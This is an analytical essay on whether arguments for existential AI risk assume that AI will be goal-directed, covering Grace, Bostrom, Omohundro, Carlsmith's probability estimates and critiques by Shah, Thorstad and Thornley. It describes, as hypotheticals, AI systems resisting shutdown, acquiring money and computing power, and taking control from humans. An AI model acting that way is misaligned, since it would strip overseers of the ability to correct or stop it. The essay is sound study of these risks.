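# Does the case for catastrophic AI risk assume, without showing it, that AI will pursue goals?

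## The argument for catastrophe and its premise about goals

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as people losing control of their own future. Deliberate misuse by humans or error could lead to such an outcome. In the best-known scenario, which requires neither, AI systems pursue goals of their own, gain power to reach them, and push humans aside in the process.

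Estimates of the danger differ widely. The research leadership of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments soon adopt aggressive policies to prevent it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of the philosophical arguments, cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and also cites theorists who doubt that the risk is significant at all. Some of this disagreement is about whether the AI systems in question will have goals, and critics say the argument for catastrophe takes for granted that they will.

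Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduced the argument to three steps. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had collected it from her reading and from conversations with people who work on the risk, and she wrote it down in order to look for holes in it. Slightly paraphrased, it runs:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one of them is likely to be goal-directed.
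2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes that those systems seek will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, they will be able to take control of the future from humans, and the future will very likely be bad.

"Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The three steps make up the standard argument, and the first is the goals premise.

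The second step rests on several worries. Nobody has a description of human goals that a machine could follow, and a slightly wrong description might still set the machine against people. Harmful goals can also be useful to a system's users for a while. A system whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until the system had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Training may also leave a system with a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Grace gives a fast version of the third step, in which a superhuman system destroys humanity with technology or strategy beyond human reach, and a slow one, in which such systems gradually collect more money and power than people do because they are more intelligent.

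Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart add two assumptions in a later version, the 2024 AI Impacts wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. They assume that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take special action against the risk. The conclusion is therefore about what happens by default. It is meant to help people decide how much effort to put into prevention, not to predict that they will put in none.

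### Thermostats, route planners and managers

A thermostat keeps a room warm by one fixed response, switching the heating on when the temperature drops below a set level. If someone leaves a window open, the heating runs for longer. A route planner is far more sophisticated. It compares a great many paths to find the quickest, but it only produces a list of turns, and a person decides whether to drive. A company manager who wants a higher profit next year may cut prices, hire, borrow or lobby a minister, and she chooses among these by judging which will raise profit. When a supplier goes bankrupt, she looks for another way to raise it.

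The manager is goal-directed. She chooses actions because they make some outcomes more likely, and she does so in varied and new circumstances. The route planner is tool AI, which answers, predicts or plans on request and leaves people to choose and act. The thermostat is at most very faintly goal-directed. Grace puts it at one end of a spectrum, followed somewhat further along by a thermostat that intelligently controls the windows, and much further along by a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a vast mining empire.

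An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in the world with little human direction. It need not be strongly goal-directed. For example, software that processes a firm's invoices overnight by following a fixed checklist is an agent, but if the checklist fails, it will not try another way to get the bills paid.

Economists have a stricter notion of pursuing a goal. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. Suppose the manager's function gives bankruptcy 0, a modest profit 60 and a large profit 100. An expansion with even odds of a large profit and of bankruptcy has an expected utility, or probability-weighted average, of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so she does better with a safe plan that guarantees the modest profit, which has a utility of 60. An expected utility maximiser is a system that always takes the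 action with the highest expected utility. Grace notes that no physical system can do this perfectly, because the computation is intractable. AI Impacts therefore uses a weaker standard, under which a system is "goal-directed" if it systematically brings about certain outcomes across a range of situations, as people do even though they make inconsistent choices.

### Why the second and third steps need the first

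Suppose a retail chain buys two superhuman AI systems. It gives one the job of raising revenue, along with access to the company's bank accounts, email and servers. It uses the other only to answer questions, such as what to charge for umbrellas in October.

The revenue system could resist shutdown and seek resources without anyone programming it to fear death or want power. It compares courses of action by the revenue it predicts from each. If management switches it off next month, it can do nothing more for revenue after that, so courses that include the shutdown tend to score badly, and plans that make shutdown harder tend to score better. The comparison also favours plans that bring in money and computing power, because both can be used to generate more revenue.

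The umbrella adviser outputs a price. If someone switches it off before the next question, the price is no worse an answer than it was. Its answers could be wrong, and a person could put a good answer to a bad use, but there is no result out in the shops that the adviser is steering towards and that a shutdown would put out of reach. The second step of the standard argument concerns whether the outcomes a system seeks are bad for people, and the third whether systems with bad aims could take control. Neither has much to apply to here. (This supposes that the adviser really is as passive as it looks. Whether a superhuman adviser could do its work without pursuing goals internally is itself in dispute.)

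Most of the argument about the revenue system would also apply to systems with other goals. Instrumental convergence, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that very different goals give reasons to pursue the same means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) listed five of these means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Even a goal as harmless as proving theorems can give a system such reasons. As Bales and colleagues point out, a theorem-proving system could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs.

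An AI "drive" in this argument is a reason to act, not a psychological urge. Bostrom compares it with filing a tax return, which almost everybody has reason to do, whatever else they want from life, but nobody has an urge to do. He also limits the claim. He derives the reason for self-preservation from a goal that "extends some way into the future", and he allows that an agent without cheap technology, or one that faces rivals as powerful as itself, may often find that gathering more resources is not worthwhile.

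Bostrom's definition has a further gap. As Thorstad observes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. The second claim is harder to establish. Most people's projects would go better with much more money, for example, but most people do not spend their lives chasing it. Both claims also concern agents that already have goals. Instrumental convergence describes what a goal-directed system is likely to do, and it gives no reason to expect that a system will be goal-directed.

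### Where the argument came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument much of its early form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. His standard example was a chess-playing robot. In a conference talk on the paper, he said that a powerful enough one would resist attempts to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

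In the same talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that attempts "to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", whatever the goal and however engineers had built the system. A system without a goal is not intelligent on that definition, so the definition assumes the goals premise. (He argued separately that such systems would become more rational in pursuing their goals, an early form of what are now called coherence arguments.) *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later compressed each drive into one conditional sentence, each beginning "If your goal is to play good chess". The same logic, he wrote, covers companies, committees and bacteria, and fails for a few perverse goals such as turning oneself off. The conditionals are hard to dispute, but they do not show that the "if" part will be true of the AI that people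 build.

In a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom combines three points into a case for extinction. The first superintelligence might be able to shape the whole future of life from Earth. Its final goals could easily be nothing like human ones, since on his view almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. And the superintelligence would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. Humans are made of useful atoms and depend on many more local resources, so the result could easily be humanity's quick extinction. The argument assumes that the superintelligence has final goals of some kind. Bales and colleagues write that the instrumental convergence and orthogonality theses both rely on AI systems having goals, an assumption that "may deserve further scrutiny".

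More recent versions state the premise explicitly. Carlsmith's 2021 version, as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* breaks it down, begins with the premises that the AI will be agentic and strategically aware, and only then turns to power. The first claim in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is that humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. So although it is fairly easy to show that the early texts assumed goals, it is much harder to maintain that nobody has noticed since. It is still an open question whether the reasons now given for the premise are good enough, and the answer depends on how strong a premise they have to support.

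### What "inevitable" could mean

Someone who calls goal-directed AI inevitable could mean that AI cannot be capable without having goals. MIRI's position is close to this view. It claims only that superintelligent AI is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior", but its deeper reason is that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. A single system that had the capability but lacked the goals would refute the claim that one requires the other.

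A more modest claim is that capable AI will have goals by default if developers carry on roughly as they do now and make no special effort to avoid it. For example, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* (2024) argues that AI able to do novel science can be expected to behave in a goal-directed way because of the specific capabilities such difficult tasks require. It argues that misaligned goals arise because training on behaviour is imprecise. To refute the default claim, a critic would have to show that ordinary development under ordinary commercial pressure produces capable AI without goals. It would not be enough for one laboratory to build a superhuman tool at great expense.

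The weakest claim is that at least some capable systems will have goals. Pointing to tools without goals doesn't refute it, because the claim allows for any number of them, however good. A critic would have to argue that nobody anywhere will build a goal-directed superhuman system, on purpose or by accident.

Grace's own wording moved from a strong claim towards the weakest. In her 2022 outline "any given system is likely to be 'goal-directed'". On the wiki page of 2024, "at least some superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed". To see how much easier the later wording is to defend, suppose that developers build 500 superhuman systems and that each has a 1% chance of being goal-directed. Then "any given system is likely to be" is plainly false. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 500 is goal-directed is 1 − 0.99^500, which is over 99%. (If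 all 500 come out of the same training method the chances are not independent, and the figure could be far lower.)

The weaker premise makes the third step harder to establish. In the example, the expected number of goal-directed systems is five, so the argument leads to catastrophe only if about five systems could overpower humanity while humanity has some 495 superhuman tools at its disposal. The 2024 page does not fully adjust for this. Its third step still supposes that "most superhuman AI systems have bad goals", which does not follow from "at least some" in the first step. This mismatch would not matter if one system were enough to destroy humanity quickly, which the page offers as one possibility. Otherwise, as the page acknowledges, whether the argument succeeds depends partly on how much badly motivated AI there is. The wiki's separate page on the premise, AI Impacts' *Will advanced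 AI be agentic?*, was still a stub at its last edit in September 2024.

Defenders have proposed four supports for the goals premise:

- Rationality: a system whose choices no utility function can describe will accept avoidable losses, so sufficiently advanced systems will come to act as if they were maximising one.
- Usefulness: a system that can take an objective and work out for itself how to reach it is worth more than one that needs a person to do the strategy, so the market will favour it.
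- Deliberate construction: AI companies are already trying to build goal-directed systems, and say so.
- Training: a machine learning process that rewards success at complicated tasks may produce a system that pursues goals even though nobody set out to make one.

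## The critics' case that the premise is missing

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published an essay against the idea that rationality alone would give an AI system goals. Commenters were still arguing about it in 2026, when one of them divided the case for catastrophe into two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the AI system, and anyone making the argument has to supply the reason why. The second is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent system, instrumental convergence will lead it to do dangerous things such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

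Part 2 cannot replace Part 1. The commenter gave the example of a system whose only desire is to avoid planning ahead and to act at random. However competent it became, it would have no use for money or computing power, because it isn't trying to reach any result. An argument that goes directly from great competence to catastrophe therefore leaves out Part 1. The commenter complained that another participant's earlier writings had tended to assume Part 1 without giving a reason.

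The other participant had just mentioned a reason. Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the score depends on results, a system that runs around in circles will score badly, and training will remove that behaviour. The commenter accepted this as a perfectly good argument for Part 1, and personally expected future powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the argument is about how people train AI systems, and does not show that every highly competent system has to care about outcomes. The commenter thought this left an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe.

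### Unstated, unsupported or false

Someone who says the argument assumes AI will have goals may mean that the premise is unstated, stated without adequate support, or false. An author can fix an unstated premise by adding a sentence. If the premise lacks support, the author has to look for evidence, and may well find it. A critic who calls the premise false also has to give evidence for expecting capable AI without goals.

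The complaint that an argument assumes AI will have goals is easy to confuse with the complaint that AI won't have them. Omohundro, for example, wrote goals into his definition of intelligence, but that is no evidence either way about whether the AI systems of 2040 will have them.

Shah objects specifically to the attempt to support the premise with theorems about rational choice. He pointed out that one can find a utility function to fit any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, so the fact that a system maximises some utility function does not show that it has goals. He agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent system that only twitched, but replied that this is a fact about what people want to build and does not follow from any theorem about rational choice.

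Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed agents. In a later comment on the essay, he wrote that it showed only that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems, not that they are wrong. When he wrote the essay, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to general AI. He later thought this more likely, and so became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, though he still did not think it clear that the approach would produce them.

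His charge still matters because it changes what people can do about the danger. If every superintelligent system had to have goals as a matter of mathematics, people could make such systems safe only by making sure the goals were good. But if AI systems will have goals because people make them that way, people could try to build something else that does the same work. One reader objected that this would not stop other developers with an incentive to build goal-directed AI. The objection is fair, but by appealing to commerce and politics, the reader concedes Shah's point that the case depends on facts about people.

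Grace also objects that the premise lacks support, and she covers more of the arguments for it. She doubts that economic pressure, training and rationality all favour the same kind of goal-directedness, or that it is the kind that would make a system try to control everything. She does not call the premise false. She writes that a gap in the argument is "not necessarily unfillable", and that somebody may already have filled it in work she has not read.

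Thorstad's work often helps critics of the goals premise, but he is arguing against Part 2. He remarks that it "may not be obvious" that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, then sets the matter aside and asks what follows if they do. He argues that a catastrophe would require many agents to seek not just some power, but enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls the claim that they would seek this much power Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

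Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad finds that their theorems mostly establish something weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. For instance, some show that agents in a model will tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which is a much weaker claim than that they will take over the world. Many also assume very little about the system's designers, so they leave out choices the designers might make to prevent the problem.

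Even someone who fully accepts the premise that AI systems will have goals still has to answer Thorstad's objection, which is not evidence for or against that premise. None of the three critics argues that the premise is false.

### Pressures of unknown strength

A defender might support Part 1 by pointing to a pressure towards goal-directedness, such as commercial demand for systems that can take an objective and pursue it. Grace objects that any such pressure presumably has a finite strength, and that a system becomes dangerous at some particular level of goal-directedness. Both quantities are empirical, and until somebody investigates them, she argues, it is unclear whether a given pressure will cause a disaster within a given time.

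Invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Imagine a scale of goal-directedness on which a rock scores 0 and a perfect expected utility maximiser scores 100. Current AI systems score 20, and commercial demand adds 2 points with each new generation. If systems become dangerous at 30, the danger is five generations away. If they become dangerous at 80, it is thirty generations away, which may be long enough for people to learn how to control them. And if customers dislike unpredictable systems so much that the rise stops at 50, a threshold of 80 is never reached at all. "There is commercial pressure towards goal-directed AI" is true in every one of these cases. (Grace suspects that goal-directedness may not be a single scale, which would make the threshold harder still to measure.)

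In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace had earlier defended one of these pressures against Shah, replying that he had treated the question as one of logical implication rather than probability. She argued that an argument from rationality need not rule out AI without goals, and that it matters if it shows that such AI is less likely. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), concludes that there will be "non-zero pressure" on advanced AI to become more coherent, meaning closer to an expected utility maximiser, provided it is already at least slightly goal-directed.

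Her two positions are compatible. Calling the pressure "non-zero" gives its direction but not its size, and she later objects that people then reason as if they knew the size. Shah's critics can therefore be right that rationality pushes AI towards having goals without having shown that it pushes hard enough to matter.

Grace also sketches a world in which the pressures are too weak. In that world, most demand is for systems like the text generator GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input in a known way without trying to bring anything about. Companies that try to make AI without goals succeed easily, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. A few systems are at least as agentic as humans, but they are a small part of the economy. She wrote this in 2022 as an example of what could happen, not a forecast, so later AI products can be evidence against this scenario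 without answering the objection behind it.

The objection shows that we don't know how goal-directed an AI must be to be dangerous, or how strong the pressures toward goal-directedness are. It doesn't show that AI is safe, since the dangerous level could just as well be low and the pressures strong. A defender might add that steady pressure will eventually push AI past any threshold. This holds only if nothing pushes back, and Grace thinks users will, because they don't want a system whose single-mindedness produces results they didn't ask for. The reasonable response is to estimate both quantities as well as one can and be open about the uncertainty, and Joseph Carlsmith has done something close to this.

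### An argument that states the premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts the premise into his definition of the systems that worry him. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that makes grants, and he calls the dangerous systems APS systems, for the three properties they combine:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
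- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. Roughly, the system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could.

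AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only a Go board. A thermostat does not plan. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request does not plan either, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own. A system that can only answer questions may still be an APS system if it plans agentically. The umbrella adviser from the retail chain, for example, could be one if it reached its prices by planning towards some objective.

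Carlsmith's requirements are much looser than those of expected utility theory. A system only has to be close enough to a planner that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It does not have to maximise expected utility, pursue the same objective in all circumstances, or care about the distant future. He admits that his concepts are muddy, and lists this among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

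He then gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build such systems. He gives the most weight to their usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve choosing actions by their likely results, and an AI system that couldn't do this would be of limited help with them. Second, APS systems may be the cheapest to build with available techniques, even for jobs that don't strictly require planning. Companies will train one general planner if adapting it is the most efficient way to automate many tasks. Third, planning may arise as a by-product. Engineers might train a system only to predict text and unknowingly get one that plans internally because planning improves its predictions.

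Carlsmith counts all of these as "incentives", a slightly odd use of the word that he explains with the example of tables. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though customers would be just as happy with tables that don't burn. In the same way, there can be incentives to build AI that plans, even though nobody particularly wants it to plan.

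The complaint that the premise is unstated therefore fails against Carlsmith. So does Shah's objection to arguments from rationality, since Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation. Whether he gives the premise enough support is harder to decide, and he provides a good deal of the case against himself. Claims that an AI system will need some ability because humans use that ability for the same task have, he thinks, a poor track record. People might have expected that writing complex code or playing the strategy game StarCraft would require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that did these things were planning at all. He also notes that most AI systems of the time lacked agentic planning or strategic awareness, which might be a clue to what the economy will want. (This clue is five years old, in a field that changes quickly.)

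A collection of specialised systems might also do the work of one planner. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with four of them. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. None of the four needs to be trying to raise earnings, but the system they form together is, so a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. People could do some of the tasks as a check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace those people as the machines get faster.

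### What the premise contributes to the estimate

Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. For each, he gives the probability that it is true, assuming the earlier ones are. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that row.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
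| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
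| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. He has little confidence in the exact numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave him totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

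The goals premise enters mainly through the second row. To see how much depends on it, suppose that a critic accepts everything else and lowers the probability of strong incentives from 80% to 20%:

0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 1.3%

The total probability of existential catastrophe within fifty years falls from 5% to 1.3%, because the probability of incentives falls to a quarter of its earlier value. A 1.3% risk is much less alarming, but few people would accept it from a power station. It is also within the range over which Carlsmith's own estimate varied with his mood.

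The critic needs a strong reason to give the premise only 20%. Carlsmith says that in the scenarios where the premise is false, AI systems that are not APS systems are "basically the only game in town". Giving it 20% therefore means being 80% confident that there will be no strong incentives to build APS systems, which comes close to calling the premise false. The complaint that the premise lacks support does not justify so low a number. It might justify 50%, for someone who thinks the arguments on the two sides cancel out, and the total would then be 3.2%. Proving the premise beyond doubt would raise the total only to 6.4%, because Carlsmith already believed it and most of his uncertainty is about the other premises.

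The calculation also exaggerates the fall, because multiplying the probabilities of the six premises counts only the catastrophes in which all six are true. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound for this reason. People might build dangerous planners even without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, and systems that don't meet his definition might still seek power.

An appendix to the report lets us estimate how much this matters. There Carlsmith condenses the argument into three premises, omitting the one about incentives. The probability of the alignment premise (the third row of the table) then drops from 40% to 35%, since without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy. Given an 80% chance of strong incentives, the probability without them must be about 15%, because 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. If a critic lowers the chance of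 strong incentives to 20%, the probability of the alignment premise becomes 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20. In the short version Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that such systems would go on to cause a catastrophe, so the total risk falls from 4.6% to 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 2.6%. The 15% is inferred from rounded figures, and changing the 35% by one percentage point would move it by five. But the calculation suggests that doubts about incentives might cut the risk by a little under half, rather than by three quarters.

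Other readers thought 5% was far too low. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, one commenter asked Carlsmith to accept at least a 10% chance that somebody would build APS systems by 2035, and about a 50% chance that existential catastrophe would follow if they did. Those two numbers alone give 5%, with thirty-five years still left in the period the estimate covers. The commenter's own probability for APS systems by 2035 was 60%, which would give a 30% chance of catastrophe. This disagreement is about how soon such systems will arrive and how badly things will go when they do, and no argument about the goals premise would settle it.

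Some doubts about goals also belong outside the second row. Carlsmith defines planning so loosely that a system can satisfy his definition and still be too short-sighted to want power, so he accounts for this possibility in his estimates for the third and fourth premises. A critic who grants the strong incentives but thinks that AI systems will have only modest, short-term objectives should lower those two estimates. Halving both also brings the total to 1.3%, with the probability of strong incentives still at 80%.

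## Whether rationality alone gives an AI goals

Of the arguments that AI will pursue goals, the appeal to rationality would establish the most if it succeeded. Arguments from customer demand or training methods depend on conditions that change from one decade to the next. But if competence alone forced a system to pursue goals, every sufficiently advanced AI would have them, regardless of who built it or why. The usual argument that it does starts with the example of a person trading fruit.

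### Three cents for nothing

In an example from AI Impacts, someone prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and would rather have any fruit than none. Suppose she has an apple and will pay one cent for any swap she considers an improvement. A dealer offers her a quince for the apple and a cent, then a pear for the quince and a cent, then an apple for the pear and a cent. She accepts each offer because she prefers the new fruit to the one she has. She ends up with an apple again but is three cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

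No utility function fits these preferences, because her number for an apple would have to be higher than her number for a pear, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's. Philosophers call the dealer's sequence of offers a money pump. A coherence argument generalises from such cases to the claim that anything whose choices no utility function can describe will accept avoidable losses.

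Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed Omohundro's early version into a prediction about AI. He argued that a strong and general enough process of improvement will remove any pattern of choices that people can easily see is wasteful, so a highly optimised AI will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people thought of expected utility maximisers as dangerous, and so concluded that advanced AI would be dangerous simply because it was rational.

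### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematics behind this is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, so a pear for certain is a lottery, and so is a coin toss between an apple and a quince. The theorem uses four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
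- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. The fruit trader breaks this condition.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.

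An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In symbols, if lottery L gives outcome i the probability pᵢ, and lottery M gives it qᵢ, the agent prefers L to M exactly when

Σ pᵢ u(i) > Σ qᵢ u(i).

To see where the numbers come from, consider a more consistent shopper, who likes apples best, then pears, then quinces. If we give an apple a utility of 1 and a quince a utility of 0, we can find the utility of a pear by offering her either a pear for certain or a gamble that yields an apple with probability p and otherwise a quince. She takes the pear when p is low and the gamble when p is high. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, a pear has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict choices she has never made. For example, a 60% chance of an apple, and otherwise a quince, has an expected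 utility of 0.6. An 80% chance of a pear, and otherwise a quince, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so she will take the first gamble.

Shah describes the theorem as a compact way to summarise preferences. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but if the agent meets the four conditions, ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to work out every choice. The numbers can be anything, so the agent could prefer quinces, human extinction or sitting still.

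He also asks what would be left of the theorem in a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything perfectly. Most of the conditions are about probabilities and would not apply, so only transitivity would remain. An AI that wanted to take over would be no less dangerous in such a world, so whatever makes it dangerous should still be there. But hardly anybody would infer from transitivity alone that an AI will take over the world.

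### A utility function for any behaviour

The theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome. In the fruit example, an outcome was a piece of fruit, but it could be a whole history: everything that happens from beginning to end, including the agent's own actions. Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function relies on being able to count whole histories as outcomes.

Take any system, and let H be the set of all histories that its behaviour could produce. Define its utility function by

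U(h) = 1 if the history h is in H, and U(h) = 0 if it is not.

Whatever the system does, the resulting history is in H, so its expected utility is 1, the maximum possible. The system is therefore a perfect expected utility maximiser.

For example, a robot arm that twitches left or right three times has eight possible histories. If it happens to go left, right, right, we give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. If it had gone right, right, left, we would have given the 1 to that history instead. The same method works for a rock, and even for the fruit trader, once we give a utility of 1 to the history in which she goes round the circle and pays three cents.

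One reader objected that a twitching robot could still be a threat, because it might seize resources to keep itself working so that it could go on twitching. Shah agreed that this would be true of a robot trying to twitch as much as possible, but his robot is a random number generator wired to some motors and isn't trying to do anything. Its utility function assigns 1 to whatever history actually occurs, so if it breaks down on Thursday, the history with that breakdown has a utility of 1. Instrumental convergence therefore gives the robot no reason to prevent the breakdown, even though it is formally a perfect maximiser.

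We choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour, so it predicts nothing. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts this and proposes a stricter test. A system counts as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. The easiest way to predict a chess program is usually to ask what somebody who wanted to win would play, because working through its code by hand would take far too long. Treating the twitching robot as a maximiser only adds work, because a program that predicts it by modelling the whole world and searching for the highest-scoring twitch would be longer than one that just prints "twitch" over and over, and no more accurate.

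The test separates the two cases well, but Shah answered that it proves too much as an argument for AI risk. Many people without technical training predict their laptop best by imagining that it wants something, and nobody thinks that laptops will take over the world. In any case, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee that any AI will pass the test.

### Three cities and $150

If the trouble comes from allowing preferences over whole histories, one remedy is to allow only preferences over states of the world at a given moment. Richard Ngo (2019) examined this remedy in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

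If the traveller's preferences concern only where they are and how much money they have, the trip is a money pump, because they could have stayed at home and kept the $150. But if the preferences concern whole histories, the traveller may like going round in a circle. Both descriptions fit the same three payments, and no coherence theorem determines which one to use.

Restricting preferences to states also rules out some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year for the next thousand years. There may be no moment when the state of the world would show whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers could be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

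The restriction doesn't even reliably convict the traveller. Nobody returns to exactly the state they left. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is a little older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. To call the trip inconsistent we have to decide that these differences don't matter, and the mathematics gives us no grounds for that. (Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used, though he stood by the broad thrust of the essay.)

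A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested a compromise in which two histories count as the same outcome if no person in our world would care about the difference between them and no evolutionary or training process would select for one over the other. Histories that differ only in the exact order of a robot's random twitches then count as one outcome, so no utility function can single out the order that actually occurred. The twitching robot is no longer a maximiser, and "advanced AI will maximise expected utility" becomes a claim that could be false. But the compromise relies on facts about what people care about and what these processes select for, as well as on rationality.

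### Agents that already have goals

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Shah's essay, agreed that the theorem does not show that intelligent systems have goals, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever meant that it did. She read him as talking only about agents that already have goals. Any such agent has to maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it.

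Yudkowsky's writing gives some support for this. He allowed that somebody might produce a powerful AI without subjecting it to the kind of optimisation that his argument requires. He gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been under strong, general pressure of this sort, which suggests that he didn't regard the claim as a theorem. Shah said that it hardly mattered whether anybody had meant the stronger claim, because readers were coming away believing it.

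The mathematics survives Shah's objection if we read it as Kosoy does, but it then starts from an agent that already has goals, so it cannot show that an AI will have any. Kosoy herself thought that knowing that such an agent is an expected utility maximiser does not tell us much, and that the theorem's assumptions are not good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour.

It is also doubtful whether having goals is enough to make a system an expected utility maximiser. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found none that shows an agent is liable to make choices that are worse by its own standards unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs,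 not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Turning the theorem into a claim about losses requires a separate money pump for each of the four conditions, and Thornley argues that no convincing one exists for completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Utilities can't represent a preferential gap, since if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have a higher utility than the album.

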